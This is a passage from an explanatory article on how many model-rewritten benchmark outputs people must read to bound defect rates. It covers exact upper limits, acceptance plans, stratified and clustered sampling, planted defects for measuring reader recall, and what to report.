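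Newer methods also let the auditor choose what to read next. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) tested one on a system that extracts 28 types of social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. People had agreed with the system's output 88% of the time overall, but only 58% for the worst category. The adaptive method learned to sample the weak categories more often, and needed fewer readings to show that the system fell short of its target. This is useful for finding out whether a rewriter fails somewhere, but the raw share of defects in such a sample would overstate the defect rate, because the method samples weak categories more often.

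### Small batches

The limits above assume that reading one output tells the auditor nothing about the others. In a small batch, each sound output the auditor reads leaves fewer that could be defective, so the exact calculation uses the hypergeometric distribution, which describes sampling without replacement.

Suppose someone reads 100 of the 198 shortened GPQA Diamond questions and finds no defects. If four were defective, all four would have to be among the 98 unread ones, which has this probability:

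> (98/198) × (97/197) × (96/196) × (95/195) ≈ 0.058

For five defective questions the probability is 0.028, so the auditor can rule out five but not four. The upper limit is 4/198, or 2.0%, instead of the 3.0% for a large batch.

The correction helps, but not enough to make sampling attractive. The auditor would have to read 154 of the 198 questions without finding a defect to rule out two defective ones, and 189 to rule out even one. An acceptance plan does not reduce the reading much. To tell a batch with two defective questions (1%) from one with ten (5%), with at most a 5% risk of either error, the auditor has to read 100 questions and accept the batch if no more than two are defective.

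Reading the other 98 questions gives a count of the defective ones instead of an estimate, and identifies each of them. For a benchmark of this size, reading all the questions is nearly always a better use of an expert's time than reading a sample.

Klie and colleagues used the exact calculation for batches of 1,000, but one of their published plans seems to contain a misprint. A figure caption gives two single plans, each allowing eight defects. The auditor reads 428 outputs under the strict setting, with rates of 1% and 3%, and 425 under the relaxed one, with rates of 2% and 5%. Recomputing the relaxed plan gives 245, so somebody probably swapped the first two digits. The smaller number also fits the paper's remark that the relaxed setting can halve the sample size.

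The paper also lists consumer's risks of 10% and 20%, but its plans of 428 and 245 outputs correspond to risks of 5% and 10%. At the listed risks, the strict plan would require 360 outputs and allow seven defects, and the relaxed plan would require 175 outputs and allow six. A benchmark maker should recompute any published plan before using it, which takes only a few lines of code.

### What dataset makers do in practice

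Few dataset makers calculate their sample size this way. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) surveyed 591 papers that introduced text datasets. Of those in which people labelled or wrote the data, 18% reported an error rate. When people checked only part of a dataset, the median sample was 200 items. None of the papers gave a statistical reason for its sample size, and many picked a round number such as 100 or 200.

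The median error rate in the survey was 6%. Finding 12 errors in 200 items gives the same rate, with an exact 95% interval from 3.1% to 10.2%. That interval is narrow enough to show that a dataset has a problem, but not to show that a 5-point difference between two scores is real. The survey recommends reading at least 500 items, or the whole dataset if it is smaller.

A bigger sample does not solve every problem, as an example from the survey shows. TACRED's creators inspected 300 items from their dataset, which covers relations between people and organisations, and estimated that 6.7% were wrong. Other researchers later inspected the whole dataset and found errors in 23.9%. Klie and colleagues cite this gap as a reason for larger samples, but chance alone can hardly explain it, because 20 errors in 300 items give an interval from 4.1% to 10.1%. The two groups must have read different kinds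 of items or, more probably, judged them differently.

Another common way to choose a sample size is to use an online calculator. Matalonga, Amalfitano and colleagues (2025) used one in *Accelerating Discovery* to decide how many of 8,482 documents to check after a language model had sorted them by relevance. The result was 368, for a margin of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence. Such calculators usually assume that the share being estimated is 50%, where the margin is widest. That assumption is cautious for an opinion poll but doesn't suit an audit of rare defects. A researcher who can tolerate 3% defects learns little from an estimate with a 5-point margin. But if the 368 documents contained no defects, the upper limit on the defect rate would be 0.8%.

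### The 25% audit of MAPS

A larger audit, in *MAPS* (Hofman, Brokman and colleagues, 2025), shows how easily people can misread a margin of error. *MAPS* translated 805 tasks for AI agents into eleven languages. A machine translation system made a first version, and a language model checked and improved it. Native speakers read about a quarter of the translations and marked whether each task was still answerable.

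According to the paper's appendix, the readers checked 2,000 translations and found 94.4% answerable. The main text gives 2,200 and 94.2%. The appendix tables cover only ten languages, with 200 translations each, so the main text's figures probably also include Chinese, the eleventh language.

The appendix calculates the margin of error for the worst case, a share of 50%:

> 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 2,000) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 points

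At the share that the readers actually found, the margin is less than half as wide:

> 1.96 × √(0.944 × 0.056 / 2,000) ≈ 0.010, or 1.0 point

For the ten languages combined, the audit was more precise than Hofman and colleagues claimed. The share of answerable translations was probably between 93.4% and 95.4%.

The audit is much less precise within a single language, because each reader checked only 200 translations. The margin of error is 3.2 points if the share is 94.4%, and 6.9 points in the worst case. In Japanese, 88.1% of the translations were answerable, so about 24 of the 200 failed, and the exact interval for the defect rate is 7.8% to 17.3%. In Brazilian Portuguese, only about two failed, and the interval is 0.1% to 3.6%. Anyone comparing an agent's scores in Japanese and Portuguese needs these separate figures, because the overall 94.4% doesn't describe either language.

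Hofman and colleagues also conclude that any systematic error affecting more than about 2% of the translations would "almost certainly have been detected". This treats the margin of error as a detection limit. The margin of error describes how far the measured share of defects may be from the true share, and it is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. The detection limit is how common a type of error must be to have a good chance of appearing in the sample at all. By the rule of three, this limit is inversely proportional to the sample size itself. In a sample of 2,000, an error that affects 0.15% of translations has a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

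By that standard the paper's claim is too modest, but readers can miss an error even when it appears in their sample. An error in 2% of the translations would appear about 40 times. Spread evenly over ten languages, it would appear about four times in each reader's 200 translations, and the reader might take it for a few unrelated slips. The readers were also asked whether each task was answerable. If a translation turned "heated to 600 K" into "heated by 600 K", the task would still be answerable, but with a different answer. A reader who checked only whether tasks were answerable could pass every such error, however many translations the audit covered.

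### From a claim to a sample size

A researcher can work out how many outputs to read before anyone starts, working from the result to be reported. Suppose a model's accuracy falls by six points on 2,000 reworded questions, and the researcher wants to claim a drop of at least three points. The tolerable defect rate is the difference, 3%, before any allowance for sampling error. The plan uses this figure as its unacceptable rate.

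The table gives two plans for each tolerable rate. Both accept a batch at that rate less than 5% of the time. The plan that allows four defects also accepts more than 95% of batches at a fifth of that rate.

| Tolerable defect rate | Outputs to read, no defects allowed | Outputs to read, up to four allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 89 |
| 5% | 59 | 181 |
| 3% | 99 | 303 |
| 2% | 149 | 456 |
| 1% | 299 | 913 |

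The choice between the two columns depends on how good the rewriter is, which the researcher can estimate from a small pilot. A judge model's approval is not a good enough reason to skip the pilot. In *KLEAR* (2026), a benchmark of rewritten Korean questions, people found defects in 49 of the 301 questions that had passed every automatic check (16.3%). At that rate, a reader has a 97% chance of finding at least one defect in the first 20 outputs. The researcher can then correct the prompt without spending days on a full audit. The pilot outputs shouldn't count towards the plan, because the researcher has already seen the results.

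If the pilot looks good, the researcher in the example reads 303 of the 2,000 rewordings and allows up to four defects. If three turn up, the batch passes, and the exact upper limit on the defect rate is 2.5%. The researcher can therefore claim a drop of at least 3.5 points, slightly more than planned. If the batch fails, the researcher can weaken the claim or make a better batch, but can't read more rewordings in the hope of a better result unless the plan allowed for it.

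The same steps apply to published results, such as GPT-5-mini's 2.21-point drop on the reworded MMLU questions. A person would have to read 135 random rewordings and find no defects, or read 412 and find at most four, to rule out defects as the whole explanation. The manual check by Cohen-Inger and colleagues can't rule this out because its sample wasn't random.

Small effects take a lot of reading to defend. Halving the tolerable defect rate roughly doubles the number of outputs a person must read. To defend a one-point difference, a researcher has to read about 300 outputs without finding a defect. When a plan calls for reading half of the batch or more, it is simpler to read everything.

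A person must read more outputs per batch when the conclusion covers several batches. If a researcher wants to be 95% sure that all ten batches have at most 5% defects each, the batches have to share the 5% chance of error. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) uses the standard solution, which is to divide that chance equally, giving each batch 0.5%. The number of clean outputs needed per batch then rises from 59 to 104.

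After the audit, the researcher should report how many outputs people read, how many defects they found and the upper limit on the defect rate. Removing those defects improves the benchmark slightly, but the measured rate still describes the batch before removal. *Delegation Intelligence in Deep Search* (2026) makes this point about its own audit and adds that only a fresh sample would show the defect rate of the released version.

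## Which outputs should people read, and how?

If three steps of a pipeline each introduce a defect into 3% of outputs, independently of one another, about 91% of items will have no defect (0.97³ ≈ 0.913). Someone who audited only one step would find a defect rate of 3%, although nearly 9% of items had a defect somewhere. If the steps aren't independent, the total can range from 3%, when the same items fail at every step, to 9%, when no item fails twice. A researcher who wants at most 5% of items in the finished benchmark to be defective can therefore safely allow only about 1.7% per step.

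Defects also add up within a long text. Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, had four AI agents write 1,440 memos about companies' results, then automatically compared 77,272 claims in them with official filings. The filings contradicted 1.17% to 1.77% of each agent's claims, but 37% to 41% of the memos contained at least one such claim. An auditor of long chains of thought should therefore count defective chains, because many chains can be defective even when the error rate per sentence is low.

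The error rate per claim was not enough to estimate how many memos contained an error, because the errors were concentrated in some memos. Memos by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, averaged 63 claims, of which 1.77% were wrong. If the errors had been independent, about 68% of its memos would have contained at least one. Only 37% did, and those averaged three errors each.

The effects of repeated rewriting are just as hard to predict. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, studied whether models make claims sound more certain when they reword them. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 20% of sentences from radiology reports after one paraphrase and in 40% after five. In sentences from scientific papers, most of the shifts came with the first paraphrase, so checking only that step would have caught most of them, compared with about half in the radiology reports.

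A benchmark maker rarely knows in advance which pattern to expect, so the safest method is to draw items at random and follow each one through the whole pipeline. The reader compares every output with the text it came from, to find where a defect arose, and compares the last output with the original, to catch gradual changes that don't look serious individually. For example, one step might turn the "rigid" container of the gas item into a "sturdy" one, and the next might drop "sturdy" as decoration.

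### A correct answer can hide a faulty step

One option is to check only whether the last step gives the gold answer. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used a check of this kind in *ReasonAgain*, where GPT-4o turned mathematics questions into small programs that could compute the answers to new versions of the questions with different numbers. They kept a program only if it reproduced the gold answer from the original numbers, which left 1,121 questions from GSM8K and 268 from MATH.

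Three experts then read 100 random cases from each set. They found errors in 8 of the GSM8K cases and 17 of the MATH cases, although every program had produced the correct original answer. The researchers therefore estimated that the reasoning was correct in 92% of GSM8K cases and 83% of MATH cases. Some of the errors were unsuitable new numbers, such as a negative value for a quantity that has to be positive, so the share of sound programs may be slightly higher.

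The gas item shows how a wrong method can pass. A program that adds 1 atm for every 300 K of heating correctly gets 2 atm when the gas goes from 300 K to 600 K, so nobody would notice the fault from the original question alone. For a gas heated from 200 K to 400 K, the program gives 1.67 atm, but the correct answer is still 2 atm.

Newer models also reach correct answers through faulty steps. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 (16%) contained a false step. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), human graders gave low marks to the reasoning behind 66 of 996 correct answers to mathematics questions (6.6%). The graders awarded points for covering standard steps, so a valid but unusual argument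 could also have scored badly.

### What a 1% check can show

Shahriar, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2025), in *The Erosion of LLM Signatures*, took research ideas from 846 computer science papers and had models propose their own ideas for the same problems. Models then rewrote every idea in five stages, first as a three-paragraph summary and then in styles such as a brief summary or an explanation for non-experts. This produced 28,764 texts. Programs trained to tell human ideas from model ideas did 25.4% worse, on average, at the fifth stage than at the first.

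The researchers conclude that rewording gradually removes the traces a model leaves in its writing. This assumes that the brief summaries preserved the ideas. If they left out what was distinctive about an idea, the programs would have had less information to use even if the style had stayed the same.

One of the researchers checked 1% of the texts, but they don't report the results. If the sample was spread evenly, it included about 17 texts from the first stage and 68 from each later one. Even if all of them were sound, the upper limit on the defect rate would be 16% for the first stage and 4.3% for each later stage. Each later stage used four styles, so the sample included only about 17 texts per style at each of those stages.

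If all 288 texts were sound, the upper limit on the share of unsound texts would be 1.0%, but only as an average over the five stages. It would have been better to read 288 texts from the fifth stage and compare each with the idea it started from. That would have tested directly whether the ideas survived, and the reader would have needed to look at earlier stages only for the texts that failed.

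### Random and targeted samples

A random sample is the right choice for estimating a defect rate, because every output has a known chance of selection. For finding faults, a better choice is outputs that look suspicious, such as texts that a judge model rejected, questions containing "not", texts that were shortened the most, or items on which the tested model's result changed. A targeted sample can quickly show what is wrong with a prompt, but its share of defects can't be used to estimate the defect rate in the rest of the batch.

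Financial auditors make the same distinction. The FRC, Britain's audit regulator, lists audit sampling and "selecting specific items" as separate ways to choose what to test.

Luo and colleagues used both targeted and random review to check their automatic verifier. Of 500 claims it had marked as supported, a simple screen for numbers flagged 22 for closer inspection. They also reviewed 120 claims drawn at random from the other 478. They kept the two groups separate because pooling them would have overstated the error rate.

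Suppose, for illustration, that 11 of the 22 flagged claims were wrong and 3 of the 120 random ones. Pooling gives 14 errors in 142 claims, or 9.9%. The random claims alone give 2.5%, which is too low for the full set because it leaves out the flagged claims. To estimate the rate for all 500, the researcher has to project the random result onto the 478 claims it represents and then add the flagged errors:

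> (11 + 478 × 3/120) / 500 ≈ 4.6%

A simpler design that avoids the problem is to draw a random sample from the whole batch first, then pick suspicious outputs from the rest. The researcher can then estimate the batch's defect rate from the random sample without any adjustment.

Luo and colleagues also reviewed 200 of the claims that their verifier had marked as contradicted by the filings, and confirmed the contradiction in 188 (94%). The verifier was therefore usually right when it reported an error, but this review can't show how many errors it missed, because the sample included none of the claims it had passed.

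### Dividing the batch into groups

Suspicious outputs can help to estimate a rate if the researcher weights them correctly. In stratified sampling, the researcher divides the batch into groups, draws a random sample from each, and weights each result by the size of its group:

> Estimated defect rate = sum over groups of (group's share of the batch × defect rate found in the group)

Choi and colleagues tested this on GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 MMLU-Pro questions, about 81% of which were correct. They grouped the answers by the model's stated confidence, which didn't have to be accurate because they used it only to form the groups. They simulated 5,000 audits of 200 answers each, using the benchmark's answer key in place of human readers.

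Reading the same number of answers from every group gave accuracy estimates that were typically off by 4.56 percentage points. Reading in proportion to group size reduced the typical error to 2.46 points. A plain random sample of 200 answers would be off by about 2.8 points, so equal division was worse than not grouping the answers at all. Equal division left too few readings for the larger groups, which held most of the answers and so largely determined the overall accuracy.

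The best possible division, which requires perfect knowledge of each group, would have reduced the error only slightly further, to 2.41 points. It gives more readings to groups that are large or have a mix of correct and incorrect answers. The choice of division can matter more when estimating how many benchmark outputs are defective. In the earlier batch of 2,000 outputs, a judge model accepted 1,873, of which 1.6% were defective, and rejected 127, of which 55% were defective. A plain random sample of 200 outputs estimates the overall defect rate with a standard error of about 1.5 points. Dividing the 200 readings in proportion to group size, with 187 accepted and 13 rejected outputs, lowers the standard error to 1.2 points. The best division, 158 accepted and 42 rejected, lowers it to 1.0.

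A researcher who doesn't know the rates can first read about ten outputs from each group and use the results to decide how to split the remaining readings. The exact upper limits from the previous section assume a simple random sample, so they need adapting. With two groups, one safe method is to calculate a 97.5% upper limit for each and average the two, weighted by group size.

### Five paraphrases of one question

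If a rewriter produces five paraphrases of every question, reading all five for 60 questions provides less information than 300 independent checks, because paraphrases of the same question tend to be right or wrong together. The rewriter may get an easily misread phrase such as "heated to" wrong in several of the five. When a question has no such phrase, all five will probably be sound, and the fifth reading adds little to the first four.

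Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies to models that classify several texts by the same person. With the same number of outputs from each question, the formula is:

> Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ
>
> Effective sample size = n / design effect

Here n is the number of outputs read, m is the number from each question, and ρ measures how alike outputs from the same question are, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always pass or fail together. For the 300 paraphrases, with ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 and the effective sample size is 100. If the reader found no defects, the upper limit on the defect rate would be about 3%, instead of 1% for 300 independent outputs.

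A sample with no defects provides no way to estimate ρ. The cautious solution is to count questions instead of paraphrases. If none of 60 questions has a defective paraphrase, the upper limit on the share of questions with any defect is 4.9%, and the share of defective paraphrases can't be higher than that. Reading one random paraphrase from each of 300 questions is better still, because it takes the same number of readings and has no such penalty.

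Asking a judge model for several verdicts on the same output also adds less information than the number of verdicts suggests. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found correlations (ρ) between 0.50 and 0.93 among repeated ratings, so ten ratings were equivalent to between one and two independent ones.

Test scores need a similar correction when they include several versions of the same question. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which treat related questions as a group. Yeadon and colleagues had three solutions to each question, so they calculated margins of error by resampling whole questions, keeping the three solutions together.

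### How to read an output

The order in which a reader sees the texts matters, because someone who has just read "a sealed rigid container" will easily supply the word "rigid" when it is missing from the summary. The reader should therefore see the rewritten question and its options first, try to answer, and write down any assumptions. Next, the reader should put the original and the output side by side and mark everything the rewriter added, removed or changed, before seeing the gold answer.

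Readers who see the gold answer early can also end up checking the conclusion instead of the reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues found this in eight models checking the physics solutions for errors. Telling the models the correct answer raised the share of wrong-answer solutions they flagged by about 30 percentage points, but it didn't help them find false steps in solutions with a correct answer. When seven of the models were told that a solution's wrong answer was correct, the share of these solutions they flagged was about 66 points lower than when they had the true answer. People may rely less on an answer key than the models did, but having them try the question first is an easy precaution.

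Attempting a question without the answer key can also expose a bad reference answer. When Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 of the physics questions, they found 16 whose reference answers were incorrect or physically impossible. They dropped another question because its answer depended on an unstated number of load cycles, for which engineers commonly use either one million or ten million. Like the gas item without "rigid", that question lacked a condition needed to determine the answer, although no rewriter had caused the omission.

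Readers should answer separate yes-or-no questions about leakage, options, meaning and sufficiency. A single quality score would hide the differences between these, and raters tend to prefer reasoning that gives the answer away. Simple questions also produce more agreement. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, six annotators read 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step was the first error. The researchers dropped a question about coherence because nearly all the ratings were the same.

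The pilot also improved the rules for annotators, who had disagreed most about reasoning that tries an approach and then abandons it. The researchers decided to count false statements made along the way as errors, but not the abandonment itself. A benchmark audit needs similar rules for background facts, changed units and abandoned attempts before the main reading starts.

Hiding which text is the original helps with some questions. Belem and colleagues showed people the two versions in random order, labeled "Text A" and "Text B", and asked which sounded more certain. This prevents readers from assuming the original is better. Hiding the original would not work for questions about leakage or sufficiency, because the reader has to know which text the tested model will receive.

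### Two readers and a third opinion

Two people should read each output independently, at least until they clearly apply the rules the same way. When they disagree, a third person can decide from their written reasons, without knowing who wrote them. Klie and colleagues found in their survey that most dataset makers who settled disagreements used a majority vote. Voting is quick, but it can overrule the only reader who noticed an error, such as a missing word.

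Yeadon and colleagues combined labels from physicists with labels from a debate between two models. Their lead author settled disagreements without seeing whether the physicists or the models had proposed each label. He or she decided 42 of the 237 cases, including 16 of the 24 in which the answer was correct but the reasoning contained a false step. The figure of 16% therefore depends heavily on one person's judgement of difficult cases, which is a good reason to publish how often readers disagreed before anyone settled their disagreements.

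A third opinion helps only if at least one reader has noticed something, and some defects are hard for everyone to notice. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system caught 71, and together they caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. People may do better than these systems, but they plausibly also find a missing condition harder to notice than a false one. The form should therefore ask explicitly about missing information.

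### Measuring what readers miss

Reading every output removes sampling error, but readers can still overlook defects. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a US standard for financial auditors, warns that an auditor may fail to recognise errors even when examining every item.

Rare defects may be especially easy to miss. People searching pictures for a target overlook it more often when it seldom appears. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage check in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Reading text is a different task, but an auditor who has passed 80 sound paraphrases in a row may well read the next one less carefully.

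To measure how often readers miss defects, the researcher can plant known defects among the outputs. The readers know that some outputs contain planted defects, but not which ones. Afterwards, the researcher calculates what share of the planted defects the readers caught and leaves all the planted ones out of the batch's defect count.

Planted defects may also keep readers alert. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), people found more rare letters when the researchers added trials that contained a target. The benefit was greatest for the kind of letter that appeared most often in the added trials. An audit should therefore include planted examples of every kind of defect, especially missing conditions. Planted defects do not replace a second reader, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases were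 no better than having two people screen each image.

Planted defects have to look natural, or the readers will seem more reliable than they are. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) used a model to insert contradictions into research papers, and human raters judged that 34% of a sample of 50 contradictions did not fit the surrounding sentences. Deleting a word such as "rigid" can plant a defect without leaving an awkward sentence. Real defects from an earlier pilot also work well.

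If readers catch 80% of defects, the rate they record is only 0.8 times the true one. The upper limit must therefore rise:

> Corrected upper limit = upper limit from the audit / share of defects that readers catch

In the earlier example, a researcher read 303 rewordings, found three defects and calculated an upper limit of 2.5%. If the researcher catches 80% of defects, the limit is about 3.2%. That is above the 3% the researcher could tolerate, so the audit no longer supports the claim of a drop of at least three points.

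The 80% is an estimate. If it comes from 16 of 20 planted defects, the true share could be as low as 60% at 95% confidence, which would raise the limit to 4.2%. If it comes from 80 of 100, the share could be as low as 72%, and the limit would be 3.5%. Each calculation combines two 95% limits, so the result is somewhat less certain than 95%. The correction also assumes that readers catch real defects as often as planted ones.

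Readers also reject some sound outputs. Choi and colleagues show that the correction used for judge models also works for human readers, once the researcher knows how often those readers make each kind of mistake. If 5% of outputs are defective, and readers catch 80% of those but also reject 2% of the sound ones, they will record a defect rate of 5.9%. Getting a third opinion on every rejected output removes most of the false alarms, but it doesn't catch any of the defective outputs that readers accepted.

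### A short audit form

The form below is for the gas item, after a rewriter shortened the stem to "Sealed container, ideal gas, 300 K, 1 atm, heated to 600 K. Pressure?" The options are still 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 atm.

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| How was this output chosen? | At random |
| What is your answer, before seeing the original or the key? | 2 atm if the volume is fixed, 1 atm if the gas can expand |
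| Leakage: does the text reveal the answer or make a wrong option less plausible? | No |
| Options: are their wording, their order and the key unchanged? | Yes |
| Meaning: does everything in the text agree with the original? | Yes |
| Sufficiency: do the text and options lead to the gold answer and no other? | No, "rigid" is missing |
| First reader's verdict | Defective |
| Second reader's verdict | Sound, "assumed a fixed volume" |
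| Final decision and reason | Defective, because the missing word makes 1 atm defensible |

The second reader's note shows how the defect was missed. If several forms contain similar notes, the researcher should add a rule about unstated assumptions and have people reread the outputs they had passed.

### What to publish

Klie and colleagues found that many dataset papers don't properly report who did the checking or how. A statement that somebody "manually verified" a sample is of little use without the result. A reader needs enough detail to recalculate the upper limit and judge whether the audit could have found the defects that matter. For the example with 303 rewordings, a sufficient report might be:

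Two physics graduates independently read 303 of the 2,000 rewordings, drawn at random with one per question. They tried each question before seeing the original or the gold answer. A third physicist settled their 11 disagreements. Three outputs were defective; two had lost a condition and one contained a hint. The upper limit on the defect rate is 2.5% at 95% confidence. The readers caught 80 of 100 planted defects, and allowing for missed defects raises the limit to about 3.5%. A separate check of 40 suspicious outputs found 15 more defects, which are not part of this estimate.

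If a pipeline has several steps, the report should give these figures for each step and for the finished items. The researcher should also publish the rewriter's prompts, the reading rules and the completed forms, including those for outputs that passed. Other people can then reread the same outputs and find defects that the first readers missed. If the questions must stay secret, the researcher can publish the rules and counts and let an outside reader check a sample in private.
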